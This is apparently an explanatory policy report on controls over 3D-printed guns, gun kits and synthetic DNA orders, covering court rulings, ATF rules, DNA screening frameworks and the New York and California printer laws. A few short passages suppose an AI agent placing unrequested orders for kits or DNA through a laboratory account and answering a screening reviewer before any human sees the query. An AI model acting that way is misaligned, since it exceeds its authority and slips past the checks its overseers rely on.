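In 2012 Cody Wilson, the law student behind Defense Distributed, leased a 3D printer from the manufacturer Stratasys. The company heard that Wilson planned to make a handgun with it and decided this was too much of a liability, according to SiliconANGLE's *3D Printed Gun Project Hits Setback When Printer is Repossessed* (2012). Wilson wrote back that the plan was legal because federal law allowed people to make guns at home and this one would not be for sale. The company's lawyers replied that Stratasys had a policy "not to knowingly allow its printers to be used for illegal purposes", according to Technoccult's *3-D Printer Company Seizes Machine From Desktop Gunsmith* (2012), which repeats a report in Wired. Stratasys cancelled the lease, and the next day contractors took the printer from Wilson's apartment.

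Stratasys did not have to prove that Wilson's plan was illegal, and he may well have been right that it wasn't. A private company can usually choose its customers without justifying the choice in court. The State Department, by contrast, later spent years in court over its order to take down the Liberator files.

The refusal did not hold up the project for long. Scientific American (2012) reported that two Texas companies soon offered printers and a place to test the guns. The project had raised $20,000 online, even though the crowdfunding site Indiegogo had shut down its first campaign. Defense Distributed had finished the Liberator by the following May. The files had been spreading for two months by July, when, according to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, JPMorgan Chase closed the bank account of an affiliated site that hosted design files and PayPal suspended the group's own account.

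Stratasys learned of the plan because Wilson was raising money for it in public. A customer who said nothing would probably have kept the printer. An AI agent placing an order doesn't need to publicise it either, so a company that relies on hearing about its customers' plans will miss most of them.

In 2015 FedEx refused to carry Defense Distributed's Ghost Gunner, a desktop milling machine that can carve the aluminium body of an AR-15 rifle without a serial number. In a statement quoted by Boing Boing (2015), FedEx said it was uncertain whether any government regulated the machine and would not ship it until it knew more. 3D Printing Industry reported that UPS said it reserves the right to refuse shipments. Adam Winkler, a law professor at UCLA, pointed out that buying, selling and using the machine were all legal.

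Wilson argued that the Ghost Gunner was an ordinary CNC mill and that only the "hocus pocus" of its marketing connected it with guns. His argument had some merit, because FedEx was reacting to the advertising. It had no plan to refuse every machine capable of making a gun part, which would have meant refusing a large share of all machine tools. If another company had sold the same machine for making guitar parts, FedEx would presumably have delivered it. Still, sellers need advertising to reach buyers, so a carrier that refuses goods because of how they are advertised can make an openly gun-related business harder to run.

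The Ghost Gunner cost $1,500 in 2015 and was still on sale in 2018, for about $2,000, according to The Texas Tribune's *Blocked from distributing plans for 3D-printed guns* (2018).

### What a print service can tell from an order

Stratasys and FedEx each had to decide about one well-known customer, but a print service or parts broker receives orders from strangers all day. Its rule against making gun parts therefore depends on how well its staff or software can recognise them. Xometry reviews whether a shop can make a part, so stopping a receiver depends on whether the engineer knows enough about guns to recognise one.

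A broker needs to know whether an order falls under ITAR, because sending a controlled drawing to a foreign shop is itself an export, but Xometry relies on the customer to select an ITAR option. That option doesn't cover most ordinary guns, which moved from ITAR to Commerce Department control in 2020, so a customer ordering a part for a common pistol can truthfully leave the option unselected.

A ban on all gun-related orders would be simpler to apply, but a machine shop would lose a good deal of lawful business. Wilson told the Tribune that plain little machine shops all over Texas make both gun parts and oil-industry parts. Federal law treats the frame or receiver as the firearm, and anyone can make most other parts without a licence. A service that refuses sights and grips as well as receivers turns away more lawful orders, and its gun-owning customers will go elsewhere. To refuse only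 receivers, a service needs staff who can tell them from other gun parts.

Some customers who order receivers are licensed to make them. ATF runs a public website, eZ Check, that confirms whether a gun licence is valid. *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a change that lets gun businesses rely on eZ Check instead of certified paper copies when they transfer guns to one another. A print service could use the same website, at almost no cost, before accepting an order for a receiver. The service would still have to make sure that the person or agent placing the order was acting for the licence holder.

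### When a shop becomes a gun manufacturer

Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, anyone in the business of manufacturing firearms for sale or distribution needs a federal licence. Some machine shops avoided this requirement by having customers buy their own blanks and pay the shop to finish them. A blank is an unfinished frame or receiver that the law doesn't yet treat as a firearm. According to Small Arms Review, ATF had long held that such shops did not need a manufacturer's licence. It reversed that position on 2 January 2015 in Ruling 2015-1.

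The reasoning depends on the meaning of two words in the act, "manufacturing" and "distribution". The act doesn't define "manufacturing", so ATF (2015) followed a 2010 appeals court decision that used the ordinary meaning, to make something suitable for use. Machining a blank until it can form part of a working gun fits that meaning, and so does printing, which the ruling lists alongside casting and forging. "Distribution" was harder because the shop seems only to return the customer's property. ATF reasoned that the shop had distributed a firearm because the customer brought in a piece of metal and left with a firearm.

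Repairing a rifle or mounting a scope on it doesn't make a gunsmith a manufacturer, because the rifle was already complete when it came in.

Some businesses wanted to charge customers to run the machines themselves. A customer would bring a blank to the shop, or to a stand at a gun show, and start the CNC machine under staff supervision. The customer could then claim to have made the gun personally, which requires no licence. ATF ruled that the business is still the manufacturer if it has "dominion and control" over the machine and decides who may use it. The ruling also names associations and societies, so a workshop can't avoid the licence by calling itself a club.

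A business that the ruling covers must get a licence, mark each gun and keep records. It can't use the same serial number on two guns, and the number must be deep enough, and in a suitable place, to be hard to remove. Licensed businesses can send guns to one another across state lines without a background check, but this exemption doesn't cover private customers. Ordering a receiver from a shop therefore becomes much like buying a gun, with a check on the buyer and a record for the police. ATF argued that without these requirements, professional shops could make untraceable guns just because their customers had no licence, which it called an absurd result.

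NRA-ILA objected to the cost of the ruling, including an expensive annual registration that ITAR then required of gun manufacturers, and predicted that some gunsmiths would give up machining. The 2020 transfer to the Commerce Department removed that registration for many makers of ordinary guns. NRA-ILA also thought that any business renting out tools would have to make sure customers didn't use them to make guns. That is a burden on a small workshop, but the ruling relies on the machine's owner because the owner is often the only other person present.

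The ruling fits a print farm well, because the farm runs its own printers and would be the manufacturer of any receivers it made as a business. It fits a broker less well, because the shop that cuts the metal needs the licence, but the broker may be the only one who knows the buyer. A leased printer like Wilson's probably falls outside the ruling, since Stratasys did not control who used it from day to day. A printer that its owner keeps at home certainly falls outside it. If an AI agent can send a job either to the user's own printer or to an outside service, as Kiln's software allows, the ruling affects only the jobs sent to the service.

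A print farm may not know that it has made a receiver. A company that makes one by mistake among thousands of brackets is hardly in the business of making guns, and federal law punishes unlicensed manufacturing only when it is wilful. The ruling gives the company a strong reason to refuse an obvious receiver, but a much weaker reason to look for ones that are harder to recognise. The company might worry that careful reviews would increase its legal risk, because it could no longer say that it didn't know.

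### The federal rule on kits

Ruling 2015-1 did not cover people who bought a blank and finished it at home. Many sellers offered blanks in kits with the other parts of the gun. They did not regard the kits as firearms, so they sold them without background checks or serial numbers. Some websites sold sets for making ten guns at a time, which a critic told the Tribune were ideal for gun traffickers.

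An ATF rule regulating the sale of gun kits took effect on 24 August 2022, according to the Federalist Society. It treats a kit as a firearm if the buyer can readily turn it into a working gun, and it treats an unfinished frame or receiver in much the same way. Sellers of such kits must get a federal licence, check buyers' backgrounds, record each sale and make sure the guns have serial numbers, as the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* explains.

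Whether an unfinished part counts as a firearm depends largely on whether it can "readily" be finished. Josh C's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Ghost Gun' Rule Unconstitutional* lists eight factors that ATF considers, including the time, skill, equipment and money needed to finish the gun. The list is open-ended and has no fixed threshold, so sellers can't be sure how borderline products will be classified. But if there were a fixed threshold, sellers could design products to fall just short of it. The trade name for a blank, "80% receiver", shows how closely sellers followed the old cutoff.

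Among the service-level controls on guns, the kit rule is probably the most useful against an AI agent acting on its own. The background check applies to a person, who usually has to complete it at a dealer's premises. If an agent ordered a kit that nobody had asked for, the kit would stay with the dealer until someone came in, showed identification and signed for it. ATF has proposed revising the rules on shipping guns to the homes of buyers in the same state, according to Wiley's alert. More home delivery could weaken this protection unless a person still had to identify themselves before the dealer shipped the gun.

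The best-known kit seller, Polymer80 of Nevada, closed in 2024, not long after the rule took effect. In 2023 the company and its founders had agreed to pay $5 million to settle a lawsuit by Los Angeles, and to stop selling kits in California without serial numbers and background checks. The rule had removed much of its kits' appeal, but the company was also fighting lawsuits from several cities, so it is hard to say whether the rule or the lawsuits caused it to close.

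### Two court decisions about one rule

In 2023 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, threw out the entire kit rule, and the Fifth Circuit agreed that two central provisions went beyond ATF's powers. The Supreme Court let ATF enforce the rule during the appeal. On 26 March 2025 it upheld the rule by seven to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*.

The challengers argued that the Gun Control Act did not cover kits or unfinished frames at all. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), Justice Neil Gorsuch concluded for the majority that the act covered at least some of them, which was enough to defeat a challenge to the rule as a whole. The ABA Journal reported that the opinion included photographs of kits and frames that ATF could regulate. The opinion did not settle how much work a kit must leave to the buyer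 before it stops being a firearm. The Network for Public Health Law thinks kits that need special tools or expertise may fall outside the act.

The Court had considered only whether Congress gave ATF the power to make the rule. The case then went back to O'Connor, who ruled on 17 August 2026 that ATF's key definitions were unconstitutional (Reuters, *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules*, 2026). He found that they were too vague to tell people when an unfinished object becomes a firearm, and that they violated the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms. Under current law, the government has to justify a gun regulation by pointing to similar ones in American history. The government cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder, but O'Connor said these were meant to prevent accidents and had nothing to do with tracing guns.

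The vagueness ruling also matters for printing, because under the rule a printed body becomes a regulated part once it is "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished frame or receiver. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) describes O'Connor's complaint that nobody can tell when that happens. His objection is persuasive for a half-shaped piece of plastic, but much less so for a box that contains nearly everything needed for a pistol and comes with the seller's promise that the buyer can assemble it.

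O'Connor's order protects only Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's current and future members, and it applies to only four of Defense Distributed's products: a pistol frame, a build kit, an unfinished receiver and a grip module. The rule still binds other sellers, which gives Defense Distributed an advantage over competitors that have to run background checks. It might also encourage those competitors to sue.

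The Justice Department defended the rule before O'Connor, although the administration had already put it under review. ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, last updated on 7 May 2026, says the agency was still doing the legal work and would publish any proposed change for public comment. Everytown Law expected the government to appeal, while Gun Owners of America, a gun-rights group, urged it not to.

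The licence requirement itself faces a more basic challenge. A jury convicted Jeremiah Deare of conspiring to deal in guns without a licence and of making false statements in dealers' records, and he was sentenced to 97 months. In *United States v. Deare*, decided on 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that the Second Amendment covers the sale of guns and sent Deare's challenge to the licence requirement back to the trial court. It did not rule the requirement unconstitutional, and the government can still argue that history supports it. But the kit rule and Ruling 2015-1 both work by placing businesses under the licensing system, so little of either could be enforced if courts struck down licensing.

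The kit rule requires sellers to keep their records indefinitely, but another 2026 ATF proposal would replace this with a fixed period of 20 or 30 years. ATF also collects records from dealers that have closed, which its staff can search by serial number but not by the buyer's name. Parsons (2026), in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, published by Everytown, estimates that the proposal could hinder about 50,000 traces a year. The effect on kit guns would come later, since few kits had serial numbers before 2022.

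### What the recovery figures can show

In official US statistics, ghost guns are called "privately made firearms". Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*, reports that police recovered about 1,600 of them in criminal cases in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, counting only those they reported to federal authorities. That is roughly a 17-fold increase. An earlier ATF count, cited by TechSpot, found about 45,240 suspected cases from 2016 to 2021, so the 2023 figure is about 60% of that six-year total.

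An increase this large almost certainly means that homemade guns have become more common. How much more common is less certain, because a gun enters the figures only if the police find it, recognise it as privately made and report it. Police forces that had seldom reported such guns may have started doing so as the problem became better known.

The figures are also weak evidence of whether the kit rule worked. By the end of 2023 it had been in force for only 16 months, and the police were still finding guns that people had made years earlier. Recoveries could therefore stay high for a long time even if the rule was effective. If police recovered a tenth of all ghost guns in circulation each year, and nobody made any more, recoveries would fall by only 10% in the first year and would still be at 73% of their old level after three years.

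A gun built from a kit with a manufacturer's serial number is no longer a ghost gun, so it drops out of the count even if its owner uses it in a robbery. The serial number helps with tracing, because the police can follow it to the first buyer. Measuring whether the rule reduced robberies would require different figures.

The clearest local decline is in Los Angeles, where ghost gun recoveries fell by 59% between 2021 and 2024. The federal rule took effect during that period, but so did several California laws, and Polymer80 settled with the city and then closed. The state's gun death rate also reached its lowest recorded level in 2024, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026). If fewer people commit crimes with guns, police will probably find fewer guns of every kind. The share of recovered guns that are ghost guns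 would be a better measure than the total, since it would at least allow for changes in overall gun crime.

California's statewide totals are harder to compare, since the conversion devices included from 2024 would hide part of any fall in ghost guns.

### From kits to printed guns

A buyer who can no longer get a kit without a background check may give up, obtain an ordinary gun illegally or print one. California claims in its lawsuit against the Gatalog publishers that the kit rules made printing more attractive. This is plausible, since printing avoids the seller who now has to ask for identification, but the national statistics can't confirm it. A Justice Department report found that criminals were increasingly using printed guns but, as Lieb points out, did not specify how many of the recovered guns were printed. The San Francisco figures in California's complaint show only that printed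 guns were in use there but were still a minority.

Printing would probably have grown even without the kit rule. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that the number of 3D printers worldwide had risen from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, and that some now cost a few hundred dollars. The designs also improved over that period. To isolate the rule's effect, researchers would need to know how many of the guns recovered each year before and after August 2022 were printed, preferably in states that had no kit laws of their own.

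The rule would still be useful if some kit buyers switched to printing. Printing a gun takes more patience than assembling a kit, and a person who wanted a gun by the weekend may not bother. If half of the former kit buyers switched to printing and the rest gave up, the rule would prevent half of those guns. It would prevent fewer as printing gets easier, and an AI agent that can find a file, prepare it and run the printer takes over some of the work that now puts people off.

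States have tried to regulate both routes. By Everytown's count, eleven generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more require them to have serial numbers. These rules are fairly easy to enforce against a licensed kit seller, which could lose its business and keeps records that ATF can inspect. A person printing at home deals with no seller after getting the printer and plastic, which is why legislators in New York and California have turned to regulating the printer itself.

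## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Print services and machine shops mostly decide for themselves which jobs to refuse. Companies that make synthetic DNA began working out common rules for refusing orders in the 2000s, and no other on-demand industry has developed its service-level controls as far. A customer orders DNA much as they would order a bracket, by uploading a file, paying and receiving a parcel. The file contains a sequence written in four letters, one for each nucleotide in DNA, and the parcel contains DNA with that sequence. Most orders come from drug companies, universities and contract research firms, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). The worry is that someone could order genetic material from a dangerous virus, or the gene for a toxin.

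### Checking the sequence and the customer

Sequence screening compares an order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Under the 2024 US framework, software had to check every 200-nucleotide window in an order, according to a guide for providers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). An order of 1,000 nucleotides contains 801 of these overlapping windows.

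An order that matches the database can still be harmless, because harmful microbes share many genes with harmless relatives and vaccine developers need pieces of the harmful ones. The framework therefore let companies exempt matching sequences that posed no known risk. Exemptions reduce the number of harmless orders that staff have to review, but too many would weaken the check.

Customer screening is a version of banks' "know your customer" checks. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) suggest that even a small company could confirm a customer's institutional email address, affiliation and delivery address. For riskier orders, it could also check licences or contact the biosafety office at the customer's institution. They point out that the criteria for a legitimate customer are often open to interpretation, so two careful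 companies can reach different decisions about the same person.

When the software flags an order, a reviewer with biological training works out what the matching sequence does and whether this customer has a good reason to want it. A university laboratory with the right permits will normally get its DNA. If the reviewer still has doubts, the company can refuse the order and notify the authorities. It also keeps a record, which may help investigators later even if the reviewer made the wrong decision.

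An AI agent that orders through a respectable laboratory's account would probably pass the customer check, but not necessarily the sequence check. If the order is flagged, a reviewer's question could alert a scientist to a purchase that nobody in the laboratory wanted, provided the scientist reads the message before the agent answers it.

### From voluntary protocol to federal framework

In 2002 researchers synthesised poliovirus chemically, which showed that the technology could be misused. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private organisations responded by writing screening software that DNA companies could use voluntarily. In 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order properly. The same year, a federal advisory board recommended that the government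 focus on the point where a customer orders DNA and a digital sequence becomes a physical product.

Companies then formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members follow a common protocol that sets how close a match must be before they flag it, when to pass an order to a reviewer and which records to keep. This makes it harder for a customer turned away by one company to get the same order from another. The US health department issued its own guidance in 2010, also voluntary, and did not begin updating it until 2022.

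Voluntary screening can put the companies that do it at a commercial disadvantage. They must pay for software and reviewers, and they sometimes delay honest customers. A competitor that doesn't screen can be cheaper and faster, while still benefiting from whatever safety the others provide.

The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House's science policy office (OSTP), tried to change this by regulating buyers. President Biden had asked for it in an executive order on AI. Researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, only from companies that screened. Companies weren't required to screen, but those that didn't would lose these customers.

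*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the two stages of screening that OSTP planned. From 26 April 2025, companies would compare orders with two existing government lists of dangerous organisms and toxins. From 13 October 2026, they would shorten the screening window from 200 nucleotides to 50 and look for other sequences known to make organisms more harmful, including ones from organisms on neither list. A shorter window can catch more of the dangerous orders, but it is likely to flag more harmless ones too, because related organisms share many short stretches of DNA.

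President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which left the framework's standing in doubt. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, he ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the replacement took 18 months. The May order also called for stronger enforcement and for a way to cover research that is not federally funded.

### The policy of November 2026

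The White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026. It still works through federal funding, but companies can no longer qualify mainly by declaring that they screen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington security organisation, describes the requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A certified company, or "Adherent Supplier", must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

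NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both the software and the suppliers. This should fix a weakness in the voluntary system. As *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains, companies had been compiling their own lists, so an order that one company flagged might pass unnoticed at another.

The verified screening services will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. An investigator could then connect suspicious orders at different companies, which no single company could do. The FBI will probably receive many false alarms.

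A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control purchasing centrally. They will be able to consult a public list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a summary for research institutions. The list will make compliance easier, but it could also reduce uncertainty about which suppliers screen, which the Institute for Progress relies on in its DNA report as a deterrent to attackers.

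*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports several specialists' reactions to the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but thought some of its key terms were vague and expected it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. The requirements take effect in phases over 340 days and reach full force in October 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

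### Who has to comply

Private laboratories, companies and individuals in the United States can still buy DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen orders, as long as they don't use federal research money. The policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders, and suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may find that simpler. NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

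The policy directly covers a modest share of the market. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases, and cite an estimate that the federal government funds about 75% of US life sciences research. If laboratories bought DNA in proportion to their research funding, the policy would cover about 23% to 30% of world purchases. The real share may well be lower, because drug companies are among the main buyers and mostly spend their own money. The policy's indirect reach could be greater, since foreign suppliers must also qualify if they want federally funded customers. Mehta and Hopkins think that rules for the entire US market could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders.

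Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend screening to the private market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026, and the House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. Large American DNA companies support legislation, which would make their cheaper competitors bear the same costs. In June, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), from scientists, security experts and former White House officials, also called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress. Legislators in New York and California have also introduced state bills.

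The United Kingdom relies on voluntary guidance, *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which its technology department, DSIT, published in October 2024. By August 2026 ministers were considering a law that would make suppliers check their customers and report suspicious requests, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

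The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, is the most ambitious plan. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen orders, whoever its customers are. National governments would audit the companies, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. As of mid-2026, Mehta and Hopkins expected the EU to adopt the act in 2027. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on public funding and mandatory regulation, which are roughly the British, American and proposed European approaches.

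Elsewhere, most companies face no screening rule. Zakaria and colleagues cite a count by IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation in Geneva, that found publicly identifiable screening at only 69 of more than 700 known DNA providers. That is just under 10% of companies, but probably a much larger share of the DNA sold, because big suppliers are more likely to screen. Other companies may screen without advertising it. China has no national screening policy, but two of its major providers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the consortium and say they follow its standards.

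Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets this target on the condition that honest customers can still get DNA cheaply and easily. If the figure of 69 companies is close to the true number, the target is far from being met.

### How well screening works

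A company that says it screens orders may not screen them well. Zakaria and colleagues report that a purchasing test in 2024 found serious gaps at most of the providers it covered, including members of the consortium. This is the best reason for NIST to test suppliers itself, because without such tests a customer or government would have to judge a company mainly by its promises.

Screening software also has to keep up with AI. A 2025 study in the journal Science found that AI-redesigned proteins exposed a weakness in the software, and providers then patched it. Encouragingly, researchers and companies found the problem together and had an organised way to fix it. But design tools will keep improving, so a list of known threats needs constant revision.

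Mehta and Hopkins favour testing software on whether it recognises what a sequence can do, and they call NIST's early work on such tests encouraging. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, a proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated proteins without making them work less well. If enough developers of design tools adopted the watermark, a DNA company could use it to learn where a design came from.

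These tests measure whether companies catch dangerous orders. Screening may also deter people from trying, which is much harder to measure. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent on screening. Such estimates depend heavily on guesses about how likely an attack is and how many people it would harm. The costs are easier to estimate, and free screening software has lowered them.

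### DNA machines in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's laboratory. The seller can check the buyer but does not receive an order each time someone uses the machine. The 2024 framework asked manufacturers to screen buyers. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, it also expected them, from October 2026, to build in a check that each sequence had to pass before the machine made it.

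The new policy is stricter. A machine from an approved supplier must refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised. Limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST has checked. This control operates in the machine but keeps one advantage of a service, because the list of dangerous sequences can be updated after the machine is sold.

But the requirement applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told Science that many existing machines could still be misused, 王 reports. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back, but doesn't require either. Laboratories have little reason to give up a working machine for one with more restrictions, so older ones may stay in use for years. The rule also has the same funding limit as the rest of the policy, so private buyers can ignore it. The proposed EU law would require screening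 functions in benchtop machines too.

### What part-making services share

Parts services screen orders less than DNA companies do, but lack of information is not the main reason. A parts broker has much the same information about an order as a DNA company, and it could train some of its engineers to recognise gun receivers.

DNA companies could start from government lists of pathogens and toxins, and a biologist can often tell from a sequence what it does. Companies that make parts to order have no comparable list of dangerous items, and a part's shape usually reveals less about what it does. A list would therefore work better for a few distinctive parts, such as firearm receivers, than for dangerous parts in general.

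DNA companies also found it easier to organise, because their industry is much more concentrated than machining. In machining, the closest equivalent to these companies is brokers, since a rule at Xometry would apply to every job it passes on. A joint protocol among a few large brokers would be a reasonable first step, though it would miss customers who go straight to a local shop.

Customer checks are less useful to a parts service than to a DNA seller. Most DNA buyers belong to an institution that the seller can telephone, so a buyer without one stands out. Hobbyists order brackets every day, so a parts service has little reason to be suspicious of a customer with no institution. Governments also have less influence over hobbyists, because they have no research grants to lose.

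Screening orders for manufactured parts has the same weaknesses as screening DNA orders, but they are worse. Few parts services have to follow screening rules beyond those on guns and exports, and far more people own 3D printers than DNA synthesisers. One missed DNA order could, in the worst case, contribute to an epidemic, which justifies paying specialists to investigate many false alarms. A missed gun receiver could get someone killed, but a broker that makes a few dollars on each bracket would find it much harder to pay for the same scrutiny.

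## The New York and California laws on 3D printers

New York and California want 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts, much as benchtop synthesisers are expected to block dangerous sequences under the new federal DNA policy. New York passed its law in May 2026 as part of the state budget, and California followed in September. As of December 2026, shops in both states can still sell printers without blocking technology. The ban on selling them will begin only if the technology is first found to be feasible, which may never happen.

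### New York's law

The New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C A. 10005--C* (2026), the budget bill as enacted, defines blocking technology as hardware, software, firmware or other built-in measures "capable of ensuring" that a printer does not start a job until a detection algorithm has evaluated the file and found that it would not produce a firearm or an illegal firearm part. Illegal parts include unfinished frames and receivers, "major components" of a firearm, and devices that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun. Every file must therefore pass the check, even the one for the sensor bracket, and a printer that can't complete the check must not start the job.

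The law also covers CNC machines. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines a "three-dimensional printer" as any machine that works from a digital design file and either builds an object by adding material or reshapes one by removing it. The Ghost Gunner, the desktop mill that FedEx refused to carry, would count as a printer, and so would a large industrial mill used only to make pump parts.

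A working group will advise on what the printers must detect. New York's criminal justice agency, its Department of State and the State University of New York had 90 days to convene the group, with experts in fields such as additive manufacturing, AI, gun regulation and consumer product safety. The group then has a year to recommend minimum standards, including safeguards against tampering. The criminal justice agency then has nine months to issue rules, and the sales ban starts one year after it issues them.

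Lieb reported that the requirement would begin in 2029 or later. The law doesn't state that date, but it follows from the deadlines. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the group will report in August 2027, the agency will issue rules in May 2028 and the ban will start in May 2029. A delay at any stage postpones the ban, because the law has no fallback date.

If the working group finds that requiring blocking technology is not technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules until the group changes its mind. The law doesn't define "feasible" or set a maximum false-positive rate. Two equally expert groups could reach opposite conclusions about a check that wrongly stops one job in a hundred, so the choice of members matters a good deal.

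The criminal justice agency may build a library of gun files, including scans of seized guns, and share it with printer manufacturers, software vendors and other experts. Developers need examples to test their software on, and getting them from the state is safer than getting them from the sites that publish them. But the library would put a large collection of gun designs in one place, so the law requires safeguards against unauthorised access and forbids recipients from publishing the files.

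The law's rules on gun files took effect in late August 2026 and did not depend on the working group. It is now a misdemeanour to knowingly give gun-making code to anyone who lacks either a New York gunsmith licence or a federal firearms licence. Possessing such code with intent to make a gun illegally or pass the code to an unlicensed person in the state is also a misdemeanour. Barros Farrar's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* calls distribution a felony, but under the enacted text the felony is making the gun or the part. The distribution offence exempts anyone who reasonably believes that the recipient won't use the code to break these rules, which should protect most journalists and researchers.

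The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) lets the attorney general ask a court to stop sales of unblocked printers and order restitution, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. It also contains a $5,000 civil penalty, but only for "gun industry members", and the penalty applies to each "qualified product", a term that covers guns, ammunition, gun parts and gun files, but not printers. An ordinary electronics shop that sells unblocked printers therefore doesn't appear to risk the fine.

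A business with both gun licences can buy an unblocked machine once the attorney general has verified the licences. The original proposal would have required face-to-face sales of all 3D printers and CNC machines. According to *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, legislators dropped that rule, which would have been especially hard on rural buyers.

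### How California's bill changed

California's AB 2047 began as a stricter proposal than New York's. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 17 February 2026, with Everytown as its sponsor. The legislature first extended the bill's deadlines and then dropped them, as shown by the successive versions reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026).

| Version | Who sets the standard | Start of sales ban | Civil penalty | Offence of disabling the check |
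|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | State, which also certifies algorithms | 1 March 2029 | Yes | Yes |
| 18 May | State, without certification | 1 March 2029 | Up to $25,000 per violation | Yes, but narrower |
| 15 June | State, which may adopt an outside standard | 1 December 2029 | Up to $25,000 per violation | Yes |
| 2 July | As in June | 1 December 2029 | Up to $25,000 per violation | No |
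| 17 August | State, after ASTM publishes a standard | Left to state guidance | None | No |
| 28 August, enacted | State, after ASTM publishes a standard | One year after state guidance | None | No |

News reports give different dates mainly because they describe different versions of the bill. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*, for example, gives March 2029, which was correct in May, but the enacted law has no fixed date for the ban.

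The June version of California's bill had the most detailed requirements. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), detection software would have had to recognise commonly shared gun files and modified versions of them, and receive regular updates. The state would have set acceptable rates for false positives and missed guns, but could not have required perfect detection. Opponents of the bill welcomed the removal of these provisions in August, but the limit on false positives, which neither state's final law includes, would have protected people printing harmless objects.

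The Senate Appropriations Committee's August rewrite made the whole bill depend on ASTM International, formerly the American Society for Testing and Materials, a private organisation that publishes technical standards for many industries. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) reported that ASTM had no standard of this kind. It speculated that senators wanted to vote for gun safety while being able to blame a body that California doesn't control if nothing came of the law.

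That may be right, but a legislature that can't judge whether a technology works also has good reason to wait for engineers who can. The June version already allowed the state to adopt an ASTM standard, and Everytown's *Leading the Way* (2026) presents the final process as a way to get advice from industry, technical experts and academics before the sales rule takes effect.

On 31 August the Senate passed the bill and the Assembly accepted the amendments by 60 votes to 18, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026). The Governor of California announced on 26 September that he had signed the bill.

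### California's rule as enacted

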